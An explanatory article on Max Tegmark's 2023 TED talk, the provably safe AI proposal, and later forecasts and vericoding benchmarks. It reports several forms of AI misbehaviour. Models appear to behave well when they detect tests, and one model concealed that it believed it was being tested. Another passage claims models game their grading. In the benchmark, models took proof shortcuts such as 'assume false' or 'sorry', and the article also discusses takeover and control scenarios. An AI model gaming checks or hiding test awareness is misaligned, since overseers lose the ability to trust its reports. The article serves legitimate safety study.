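# Max Tegmark's 2023 TED talk "How to keep AI under control" and the case for provably safe AI

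## What did Tegmark say in the talk, and how has its warning held up?

*How to keep AI under control* (2023) is a ten-minute TED talk by Max Tegmark, a physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Tegmark warns that AI smarter than people may be only a few years away. He proposes that people trust a powerful AI system only if it comes with a mathematical proof that it meets requirements humans have set.

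Tegmark has written two bestsellers, *Our Mathematical Universe* and *Life 3.0*, and more than 300 publications, according to his TEDAI speaker page, *Max Tegmark*. His recent research is on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithms and facts a neural network has learned. He is also president and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that has campaigned since 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

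Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI that is far more capable than people at them. Today's leading systems are black-box models, which means they are trained neural networks whose inner workings nobody can fully explain, even though anyone can observe their behaviour. Tegmark wants to use formal verification for safety, which means proving mathematically that a program or device meets a precisely written requirement in every case the requirement covers.

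### From the 2018 talk to the pause letter

The 2023 talk follows up on Tegmark's 2018 TED talk, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, in which he said that the danger from superintelligence was its competence and had little to do with malice. People drove the West African black rhino to extinction because they were smarter than rhinos and had different goals, even though they didn't hate them. He also described recent advances, including robots that could do backflips though "not long ago" they couldn't walk, according to the subtitles on Amara. Most AI researchers then expected AGI within decades.

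In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model. Later that month FLI published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading lab paused. In October Tegmark (2023) explained in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, a submission to a US Senate meeting, that the six months were meant to give institutions, scientific understanding and safety tools time to catch up. He complained that many headlines had missed that FLI wanted "merely a stepping back from the dangerous race" to ever-larger black-box models, and that it wanted research to continue on making existing systems safer and easier to interpret.

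Tegmark gave the talk on 17 October 2023 at the Herbst Theater in San Francisco, at TED's first conference devoted to AI. Two accounts by people in the room, the cardiologist Eric Topol's and Ars Technica's *At TED AI 2023, experts debate whether we've created “the new electricity”* (2023), place him on stage that day. TED's daily podcast carried the recording on 22 December. The talk can't be from TED2023, held in Vancouver in April, because Tegmark cites findings about Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in July. AI also dominated the early part of the Vancouver conference. Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023) reports that most of the audience there raised their hands when asked if AI excited them, and most did so again when asked if it scared them.

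### The argument, in order

According to Video Highlight's *How to Keep AI Under Control*, a machine-made summary of the recording, Tegmark opens by saying he had warned about superintelligence five years earlier and admitting that things had gone even worse than he expected. Ars Technica quotes him as saying, "I never thought governments would let AI get this far without regulation."

He then returns to a picture from 2018 of a landscape in which every spot is a task. The height of the ground represents how hard it is for AI to do that task as well as a person, and the sea level represents what AI can already do. The sea keeps rising, and AGI arrives when it covers all the land. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all say their goal is AGI. Expert estimates of the time until AGI had recently fallen from decades to a few years, and some experts thought superintelligence would follow within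 a few more. Topol noted a figure of two to three years "before we get outsmarted".

Tegmark then argues that AI is advancing quickly, using mostly visual examples. Robots that once struggled to walk now dance. He compares images that the generator Midjourney made from the same prompt in successive years, then shows a deepfake of Tom Cruise. He says language models have arguably passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. For sceptics who think such models only shuffle words, he cites interpretability research by his own group. The group had found a map of the world inside Llama 2, meaning that the model's internal activity encodes where places are. It had also found geometric patterns that separate statements the model represents as true from those it represents as false. These findings are better evidence than the dancing robots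 because they concern what a model has learned, rather than only what it can be made to produce. However, they are little help in judging how soon AGI will come.

Tegmark then turns to what happens by default and cites Alan Turing, the founder of computer science. The line "we should expect the machines to take control" is Turing's, from 1951, though Topol reports it as Tegmark's own. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, a longtime AI safety researcher, open *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the paper behind the talk's proposal, with the original wording. The quotation shows that the worry is old, but it does little to show that the worry is right, because Turing only supposed that thinking machines are possible and gave no date or mechanism.

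Tegmark also cites living AI leaders. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said in a January 2023 interview that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said in a podcast interview that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization was 10–25%. The machine-made summary gives this figure as the risk of human extinction, which is a narrower category. These warnings carry some weight because they come from people whose money and reputations depend on AI, but they are still opinions, and nobody has a track record of estimating such probabilities.

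Tegmark next argues against fatalism, noting that people went almost straight from dismissing AGI as decades away to calling it inevitable. A week after the talk, he gave the Senate forum the example of an OpenAI blog post that described superintelligence as "inherently part of the technological path we are on". He answered that companies are choosing to build superintelligence in pursuit of investment and profit, and could choose otherwise.

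Tegmark says the field lacks a convincing plan for safety. Its main method is testing, in which evaluators try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour and report what they find. Tegmark and Omohundro explain that tests can reveal a problem but can't establish that none exists, because nobody can try every input and a clever adversary will look for the ones nobody tried. Passing tests is a reason to lower the estimated risk, but not to zero, and Tegmark thinks the risk must be zero when the opponent is smarter than the testers.

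Tegmark proposes provable safety, in which people write the requirements for a tool, and a powerful AI supplies both the tool and a proof that it meets them. He illustrates this with a small program for adding numbers. He grants that the full version needs time and work, but says most of what people want from AI doesn't require superintelligence. He ends by comparing the intellectual power AI has given people to the wings of Icarus, who flew too close to the sun, and asks people to pause the race to superintelligence and keep the rest of AI.

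### How people received the warning

Few people have answered the talk itself in print. At the conference, Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who gave the opening talk, made the opposing case. He sees AI as "the new electricity". In an interview with Topol afterwards, he acknowledged problems but expected them to recede, and denied that AI would amplify people's worst impulses, take their jobs or wipe them out. Topol regretted that the organisers had given Ng and Tegmark separate talks and no discussion. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, held a view somewhere between theirs. He kept to his 2009 forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and said he would slow things down if he had a magic wand.

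Most of the published criticism concerns the pause letter and talk of extinction in general, and the critics disagree with one another. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, answered the letter within days. They said it dwelt on imaginary future minds while companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and flooding the web with synthetic text. They argued that responsibility lies with the people who build and sell these systems, and that the law should make those people disclose what they trained on. Ng objected on practical grounds that labs would not all stop unless governments made them, and he said that governments set a terrible precedent when they halt a technology they don't understand.

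Ng was right that a voluntary pause would fail. The argument about present harms is harder to settle. Tegmark's Senate proposals also addressed some of those harms. He wanted legal liability for developers and independent audits of both general systems and narrow AI in high-risk uses. He cited social media as a warning, because recommendation algorithms optimized for engagement had already spread fabricated news and harmed mental health. A person can worry about both present harms and extinction, and the rules that follow from the two concerns overlap. That doesn't answer the complaint about attention, since Senate time spent on extinction leaves less for working conditions.

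Others doubt the extinction claim itself. AI scientists were openly split by May 2023 (O'Brien, 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*). In *TED, AI, and the test of time*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, looked back after a year on the speakers at the April 2023 conference. He judged that the world was no closer to a machine with "the wherewithal or the motivation" to annihilate humanity, but added that this was no guarantee for the future. Someone who predicts catastrophe should be able to point to a machine that is getting closer to causing one, and that was difficult in 2024.

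It is less difficult now, at least when it comes to the wherewithal. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Hardin (2026), in *White House working group on AI*, wrote for FLI, a campaign group, that the model "could have wreaked havoc on the internet". *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a more measured assessment from the research group Epoch AI (June 2026), found a real jump in exploiting software flaws but an unclear gain in finding them. On the overall danger, the evaluation group METR (October 2026), in a review of Anthropic's risk report, thought it likely that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July. Its main reason was that the models weren't capable enough, rather than that Anthropic had made them safe. On that reading, Marcus can still claim to be right about the present,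 but this reassurance weakens as models become more capable.

### The forecasts, three years on

The dates in the Tegmark–Omohundro paper come from Metaculus, a website that pools many people's predictions. In September 2023 the median forecast for AGI was 2027 on one question and 2032 on another, because the questions define AGI differently. The earlier date is for a "weakly general" system, which must pass a fairly undemanding Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The later date is for a system that can pass a much tougher Turing test and direct a robot to assemble a model car from instructions. Many people would not call the first system AGI, and it falls well short of matching people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

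Neither year has arrived, so neither forecast has failed. But the two-to-three-year timeline that Topol heard ended in October 2026.

AI has plainly outsmarted people in some areas since the talk. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems. The expert committee that accepted the result published its report as *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026). Robots have gone from dancing to packing car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, as Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026). Yet *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) gave models questions that people find easy, and the five best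 averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and small changes of wording. Tegmark's landscape doesn't allow for AI to solve some of the hardest problems while still missing easy ones, because its water has one level and should cover all the low ground before it reaches a summit.

This unevenness helps explain why forecasts made in 2026 are so far apart. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an exceptional record) said 2047. Because the question covers every such occupation, a single one where AI lags can delay the date by years. The panel also answered in April and May, before the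 autumn's results in mathematics.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, was far more alarmed in November, when he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets'* in Forbes Australia (November 2026). He argued that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, had earlier guessed that superintelligence was five to 20 years away, in remarks that Worth reported after the release of GPT-5. In Toronto he said it was closer than expected.

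The panel and Christiano were answering different questions. An AI system could seize control of important infrastructure without being a better lawyer than 90% of lawyers, so a person could accept the panel's date and still fear a takeover by 2029. Presumably few people do, and the gap reflects real disagreement about how dangerous an AI with uneven abilities can be. Tegmark's broad claim that AI would advance much faster than people assumed in 2018 has held up well, but his shortest timeline hasn't if being outsmarted means being outsmarted at nearly everything. Foster (2026) reported in *AI leaders call for a slowdown* that Amodei, whose risk estimate Tegmark used in 2023, published an essay in September 2026 arguing that AI is now advancing at an unsafe pace.

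### The policy Tegmark drew from it

Tegmark's favourite comparison is with medicines. In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until it has satisfied the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and works. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted the same for potentially harmful AI, but with automatic enforcement. The law would require makers of powerful hardware to ensure that it won't run any program that lacks a proof of compliance.

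Tegmark asked the Senate for something closer to ordinary regulation. Developers would need an independent audit and a licence before deploying highly capable general systems, and would bear the burden of proof. He also wanted cybersecurity standards, registration of large amounts of computing power, a central federal authority, liability for harm and more public money for safety research. He answered the charge that regulation kills innovation by citing Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979. He argued that better oversight could probably have prevented the accident, after which the country authorised no new nuclear plants for over 30 years.

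In that statement, Tegmark told the senators that superintelligent systems "by definition cannot be understood or effectively controlled by humans". This seems to conflict with the talk he had given seven days before and with the paper's main argument, that people could control a superintelligence by proof. The claims are consistent only if he was telling the senators about the systems that companies are building now. The statement allows that reading, because he proposed withholding licences "at least until" people can be certain of sufficient safeguards.

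In December, in *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk to safety researchers, Tegmark (2023) said that AGI without provable safety bounds, or "quantitative safety bounds at least", should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without figures for how many patients will suffer bad side effects. The quantitative standard is much weaker than proof, since a drug trial yields only a percentage with a margin of error. A regulator that accepted such figures for AI would be more likely to be established than one that required proof.

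Critics have objected to the drug comparison on two grounds. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that slow approvals cause deaths. The FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. By the estimates cited there, such delays lead to thousands of deaths a year. The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* (2024) is friendlier to regulation but calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It recommends applying specific FDA-style tools at specific points in the AI supply chain, and notes that there is no agreement on what counts as efficacy for AI. Unlike a drug, which treats a named disease, a general-purpose model has no single job against which a regulator could weigh its risks.

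Tegmark answers the argument from delay by saying that people don't need the systems he would hold back. He told the Senate forum that the AI of 2023, with further refinement, could deliver nearly all the benefits anyone had yet conceived. That now looks too strong. A lasting freeze at the 2023 level would have prevented the Yang–Mills proof, which came from a system far beyond GPT-4, but a ban on superintelligence alone would not have. FLI has since called for a moratorium on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus and public support. Tegmark defended that position in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a debate with the former White House adviser Dean Ball. Ball stressed experimentation, competition and the practical hurdles, and the two spent a good part of the debate on how an FDA for AI would work.

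The idea reached the centre of American politics in 2026. In May, after reports that the White House was considering a veto over new models, the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) objected that the same approach had held back promising medicines. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders invited Tegmark, Hinton and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra to brief senators of both parties in private (Stan, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, 2026). Tegmark then told Fox that concern was finally breaking through in Washington and that he wanted an "FDA for AI" (Cirrone, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, 2026). Days later, Sanders unveiled a bill that would go further, banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until new federal safety rules exist (Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take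 a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026).

The administration was less receptive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in October that alarmism without solutions is not leadership, and that the United States would propose a system with China for warning of AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). That criticism doesn't fit Tegmark's 2023 talk well, since he proposed a very specific solution in it.

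## How would a provably safe AI system work?

In Tegmark's scheme, people write a specification, a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do. The AI then writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A proof checker, which is a small, simple program, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. People can run the AI's program if the checker accepts the proof; otherwise they throw the program away, however well it seems to work.

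The program and the proof may both be far too long for anyone to read. Tegmark raised this worry in his December 2023 talk to safety researchers, and his answer is the proof checker. The one he had in mind is for Metamath, a language for writing out mathematical proofs in full, and takes only about 300 lines of Python, which a programmer can read in an afternoon. An AI that was incompetent, or that was trying to slip something harmful into the program, would have to get a false theorem past fixed rules that people understand. That is why Tegmark and Omohundro let the AI write the code and the proof but never the checker.

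People still have to trust the 300 lines, the computer that runs them, and above all the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to write the specification, with help from AGI to make sure they have included everything they want. People would then have to trust the AGI to some extent, because no checker can tell whether a requirement is missing. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with requirements that are easy to state, such as keeping anyone without valid credentials out of a computer, and leaving "don't drive humanity extinct" for later.

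Even a requirement that is easy to state can fail to capture its purpose. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code that guarded US nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was 00000000. It would still have been possible to prove that the missiles launched only when someone entered the correct code.

### Why checking is easier than finding

A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. Tegmark compares finding a valid proof to finding a needle in a haystack, while a checker only has to confirm that the proof it is given is valid. The Metamath checker takes about twice as long to check a proof that is twice as long, whereas each extra two-way choice doubles the work of a blind search.

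Tegmark and Omohundro think AI can avoid much of this by splitting proofs into parts. Suppose a proof takes 40 steps, with two options at each step. A blind search has 2^40 candidates, or about 1.1 trillion. Given a statement that the proof must reach after 20 steps, the AI can search for two 20-step proofs separately. That leaves 2^20 + 2^20 candidates, or about 2.1 million, roughly 500,000 times fewer.

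The saving depends on guessing a halfway statement that is both true and useful. Tegmark and Omohundro expect good guesses to exist for software because competent programmers already split large programs into parts and have an informal argument for why each part works. They could also point to AI's progress at proving theorems. An OpenAI system had proved 56.5% of Metamath's theorems in 2020, and one from Meta had reached 82.6% in 2022. Proofs about large programs were much further behind. People had managed this for seL4, the core of an operating system, but only with "gargantuan effort".

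### Getting the program out of a black box

The most direct way to get a program is to have a language model write it. But nobody knows how to write ordinary code that translates languages as well as a neural network does, and a network that translates well can't necessarily explain how it does so. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI might need to be at least as capable as AGI before it could turn all its own knowledge into code, and that by then it might be too late.

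So they propose a second route, in which another AI examines the network and works out what it has learned. Tegmark called the two systems the AI learner and the AI neuroscientist in his TED slides, according to Mayer's *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification* (2023). The learner trains a network, and the neuroscientist then extracts the network's algorithm in a form that people can follow more easily, such as a Python program.

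Neural networks learn well because a small change to their internal numbers makes a small change to their output, so training can work out which way to adjust each number. This doesn't work for Python programs, because changing one character usually breaks them. Once a network is trained, though, ordinary code could in principle do the same job. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore expect that powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks. They also suggest that the code could be more efficient, because older methods beat networks at basic tasks such as filling in values between known data points. That result is weak evidence about translation or conversation.

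### The addition example

Tegmark illustrates the second route with addition. His group trained a recurrent neural network, which reads its input one step at a time and keeps a few numbers as memory, to add two binary numbers. It added perfectly in tests, but nobody had programmed the method, and it wasn't obvious from the network's weights. An automated tool then found that the memory had only four distinct states, just enough to store two binary digits, one for the digit to write down and one for the carry.

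The resulting Python program adds numbers the way children learn to at school. Starting from the right, it adds the two digits and the carry at each place, writes 1 if the total is odd and 0 if even, and carries 1 if the total is 2 or 3.

To prove that this always works, one needs an invariant, a statement that stays true every time the program goes round its loop. Here it is that after k digits:

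output + carry × 2^k = the sum of the numbers formed by the last k digits of each input

Before the program starts, everything is zero and the invariant holds. At each step, the two new digits plus the old carry must equal the digit written plus twice the new carry. The two new digits and the old carry have only eight possible combinations, and the equation is true for all eight. Since the new digits are each worth 2^k, the invariant still holds after k + 1 digits. The same argument applies to every later digit, so the invariant holds for numbers of any length.

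For 1011 + 0110, which is 11 + 6, the steps are:

| k | New digits | Carry in | Digit written | Carry out | Output + carry × 2^k | Sum of the last k digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 + 8 = 9 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| 4 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 + 16 = 17 | 11 + 6 = 17 |

The last carry goes in front, which gives 10001, or 17.

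The table tests one pair of numbers. Testing all of the roughly 3.4 × 10^38 pairs of 64-digit binary numbers would take a computer around 10^22 years at a billion pairs a second, but the proof covers them all by checking eight cases.

Tegmark said in December 2023 that his group had used Dafny, a tool for writing programs and proving them correct, to show that the extracted program adds "any numbers whatsoever". The proof his group published covers only binary numbers with exactly ten digits, though *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) also describes it as covering any binary numbers. There are only about a million pairs of ten-digit binary numbers, so a laptop could try them all. The program also has nowhere to put a carry from the tenth digit, so 1023 + 1 comes out as 0. Dafny accepts this because the specification calls for ten-digit computer arithmetic, which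 also drops that carry, rather than ordinary addition.

The invariant shows that none of this is hard to fix. But the researchers also converted the program to Dafny by hand and wrote the annotations themselves, so only the extraction was automatic.

### How well extraction has worked

Michaud and colleagues tried their tool on 62 small tasks, such as adding up the last few numbers in a list or checking whether brackets balance. For each task, it looked for the smallest network that got everything right and rewrote the network's weights in a simpler but equivalent form. It then matched the memory states to binary digits or whole numbers and searched for short formulas that reproduced how the states changed.

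This gave a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks, or 52%. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 of them when given a pair of ten-number lists for each task, and it missed 13 that the tool solved. The tool failed on nearly half the tasks even though the researchers had already dropped every task that their tiny networks couldn't learn perfectly.

The failures show how fragile the method was. The tool could extract addition in base 2 but not in any base from 3 to 7, although carrying works in much the same way. In many of the failures, noise put a few wrong entries into an otherwise correct table. In others, the network stored information as continuous quantities, but the tool was designed for discrete ones. Some of the successes were strange. The program for keeping a running total starts at 884, subtracts each number as it arrives, and then reports 884 minus what is left. It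 can still be proved correct, but this isn't what most people mean by making a network understandable.

Progress since then has been slow, at least on complete explanations. Hilton (2026), in *AlgZoo*, reported that the Alignment Research Center had more or less fully understood some networks in a test collection, the largest of which had 32 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Its researchers had put substantial effort into a network with 432 parameters, which only has to find the position of the second-largest number in a list of ten, but failed to fully explain it. The center's standard is demanding, since a full explanation has to account for the network's accuracy by reasoning from its structure, without relying on examples. But a safety proof needs that kind of reasoning, and the largest language models have trillions of parameters.

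The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved away from seeking complete explanations of how models work. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's team had aimed mainly to fully understand the mechanisms of models, but now focuses more on work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are present-day safety needs, such as investigating why models misbehave and catching problems that don't appear in their written reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

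Anthropic has had more luck translating a model's internal activity into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which one model describes the activity in words and a second tries to rebuild the activity from the description. This helped auditors find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. However, the training rewards descriptions for allowing a good reconstruction, not directly for being true. The descriptions are useful evidence about a model, but a proof checker can't verify them.

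Some researchers are more optimistic. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that networks looked tangled mainly because of fixable problems in older designs. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also conclude that single neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. If they are right, extraction is more likely to work than it seemed a year ago. But knowing what most neurons respond to is still much less than having a program that does what the network does in every case.

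Tegmark suggested a shortcut in 2023. He expected that most of a language model's parameters store facts, so researchers could move the facts into a database and prove things only about the small part that does the reasoning. Shone and Dunlap found that models spread each fact out, though in a way that people can interpret, which makes the separation harder but probably not impossible.

Tegmark has since put more emphasis on having the AI write the code itself. In a November 2025 talk, he conjectured that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can export. He pointed out that cats can't code at all, while people can write down a modest fraction of what they know. He also cited early results in vericoding, where an AI writes both the program and the proof. If the conjecture is true, nobody needs to finish the science of interpretability first. But two species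 are weak evidence of a trend, and the conjecture raises again his own worry from 2023, that an AI able to explain itself this well might already be an AGI.

### Chips, contracts and a bioweapon

Proofs don't protect anyone if people can still run programs that lack them. Tegmark and Omohundro's answer begins with proof-carrying code, software delivered with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. George Necula proposed it in the 1990s to guarantee modest properties, such as that a program never mixes up different types of data.

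Proof-carrying code would run on provably compliant hardware, which comes with a proof that it meets its specification. One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples is a plane that won't fly into buildings. Their most important example is a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, that won't run code without a valid proof. They also propose "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks that an action follows the rules before a machine can take it. These extend blockchain smart contracts to things like drones and factories. A "meta-contract" would control how people create and change the other contracts, for example through a voting procedure.

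To show how this fits together, they take a scenario in which terrorists use an AGI to design a deadly virus, pay a lab to make it, spread it with drones, and flood social media with bots. Under their scheme:

- The AI that designs molecules would not produce the virus without a proof that it was safe for humans.
- Data-centre GPUs would not run an uncertified AI that lacked this restriction, and chip factories would not sell GPUs without the check.
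- The machine that makes the DNA would want its own proof of safety before starting.
- The drones would not take off without one either.
- The bots would need proof that they were human.

A single working check could be enough. If the DNA machine refuses, it doesn't matter much that the terrorists have found one of the many old, unrestricted GPUs people already own. But the checks aren't fully independent. If the design AI and the DNA machine use the same definition of "safe for humans", one mistake in it defeats both checks. That definition is also far harder to write than the one for addition, and critics doubt that formal models can capture the physical world well enough.

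Attackers can also target the devices themselves. Tegmark and Omohundro would have hardware erase its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering, and in some cases destroy dangerous materials too. They acknowledge that this creates a new weakness, because someone could trigger the erasure or destruction deliberately to disable a device. They would secure nuclear weapons and biohazard labs first, then GPUs and the factories that make them.

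### Is proof the only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" in the title of their paper. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Even the largest computer has a finite number of states, so they argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A powerful enough AGI may well find it, and a malicious one will use it.

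The first step is sound for a finite machine with a complete description. It hardly depends on Gödel's result, because one could check every state the machine can be in, and the list of checks would be a proof. But that list could be extremely long. A device with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A much shorter proof may or may not exist. So if engineers look for a proof and fail, they can't conclude that the system has a flaw. It could be safe but have no proof short enough for anyone, even a superintelligence, to write down.

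A flaw can also exist but be useless to an attacker. Nobody can prove that an intruder will never get past a random 128-bit key, since the intruder might guess it. But each guess has about a 1 in 3.4 × 10^38 chance of being right, and intelligence doesn't improve the odds of a random guess. Tegmark and Omohundro also rely on such low odds, because their provable contracts check cryptographic signatures, which someone could in theory forge by luck. One open problem they list is how to prove that the probability of a bad outcome is below a set limit, which seems a better goal than proving that it's impossible.

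They have a stronger argument that doesn't depend on Gödel. When an AI is smarter than the people judging it, most evidence of its safety is suspect, because the AI can manufacture it. For example, it might behave well in tests because it has noticed that they are tests. A valid proof holds whatever the AI intends. This is a good reason to want proofs wherever possible, but it doesn't show that every other approach will fail.

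The paper ends with a weaker claim, that this may be the only *guaranteed* solution. That is close to true by definition if only a proof counts as a guarantee. Tegmark and Omohundro say that anyone with a different approach should explain how it guarantees success, but someone could reasonably reply that their approach makes disaster much less likely without guaranteeing success. Tegmark and Omohundro also ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. Either sum could pay for many other ways of reducing the risk, so the case for spending it on proofs depends on how much safety they would add, which Gödel's theorem doesn't establish.

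## Can AI write software together with a proof that it is correct?

In the talk, Tegmark predicted that AI would transform formal verification and how people write programs. This is the easiest of his predictions to check, and so far the evidence supports it.

In 2023, verification was slow work for specialists. Verifying the seL4 kernel's 8,700 lines of C took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). AI's 82.6% score on Metamath was for theorems about mathematics, not programs.

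Language models suit this work because their mistakes do little damage. If a model makes up nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again, as Kleppmann (2025) pointed out in *Prediction*.

### The vericoding benchmark

Tegmark's group ran the most direct test. In September 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues released 12,504 formal specifications, 6,174 of them new, with their paper *A Benchmark for Vericoding*. They tested nine off-the-shelf language models on the specifications that passed their quality checks.

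One sample task is again binary addition. In its specification, a list of digits is valid if every entry is 0 or 1, and a list stands for its first digit plus twice the number that the rest of the list stands for. So [1, 1, 0] stands for 1 + 2 × (1 + 2 × 0) = 3. Given two valid lists, the program must return a valid list that stands for their sum. The model has to fill in both the program and the proof. The lists can be any length, so a program that dropped the last carry, like the ten-digit one Tegmark's group had extracted from a neural network, would fail.

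Once the model has filled in the blanks, a script checks for known ways of cheating and the language's checker tests the whole file. The model succeeds only if its answer passes both checks. Otherwise it gets the error messages and tries again, up to a total of five attempts, or ten for tasks with very large numbers.

| Language | Specifications released | Tasks behind the success rate | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
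|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 2,334 | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus (for Rust) | 2,334 | 2,166 | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 7,141 | 2,361 | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The 82%, 44% and 27% success rates that Tegmark quotes are for all nine models combined, and no single model came close to them. The Lean rate also excludes 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, of which the models together solved 42%.

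Dafny is the easiest of the three because an automatic solver does most of the reasoning and numbers are treated as ordinary integers of any size. Verus checks Rust programs, so the proof must also show that no number becomes too large for the memory allotted to it. In Lean, the model must write much more of the proof itself. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models' training in Lean was mostly on mathematics. They also note that a person writing Lean can constantly see what is left to prove, while the models were shown this only five times per task. *AlgoVeri* (2026) later tested models on 77 classical algorithms with identical specifications in all three languages. Dafny was still the easiest, but Gemini-3 Flash solved only 40.3% of the problems in it.

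Bursuc and colleagues also tested an easier task, in which the Dafny program already exists and the model only has to get it through the checker. The best single model's success rate rose from 68%, set by Claude 3 Opus in June 2024, to 89%. That is fast progress, since it cut failures by about two thirds. Tegmark describes a larger jump, from 68% to 96% in a year, but the 96% is for several models combined.

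The models sometimes used shortcuts instead of proving the code correct. In Dafny and Verus, a program can include the line "assume false", from which anything can be proved. Lean has a placeholder called "sorry" that stands in for a missing proof. A model could also replace the requirement with one that is always true. The researchers blocked all three shortcuts.

Weak specifications are harder to block. Suppose the specification for a sorting program says only that its output must be in order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. The proof that this program is correct would be valid, but the program would be useless. Requiring the output to be as long as the input doesn't help much, since a program could still turn [3, 1, 2] into [0, 0, 0]. The specification must also require every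 value to appear as many times in the output as in the input.

The researchers inspected five random successes for each language and source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations, so in roughly a quarter of these successes the AI solved a different problem from the one intended. They found no poor translations in Dafny, so correcting for these errors would mainly lower the scores for Verus and Lean, which were already below Dafny's.

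### Harder tests in 2026

Newer benchmarks use different tasks, so their scores are not updates to the 2025 figures. *VeriContest* (May 2026) tested models on 1,006 competitive-programming problems, requiring them to write the specification as well as the Rust program and the proof. The strongest model wrote correct code 97.51% of the time when given a description in English, but only 57.16% of its specifications and 13.82% of its proofs were correct. It got all three right for 6.76% of the problems.

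In August, *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) extended testing from single functions to 43 whole projects with many interdependent files. The coding agents had full use of Lean's tools, and a project counted only if the agent proved every specification in it. The best agent finished 27. Every agent failed on the same ten projects, mostly because the agents tried to prove each specification separately and didn't build the shared library of smaller results that a large proof needs.

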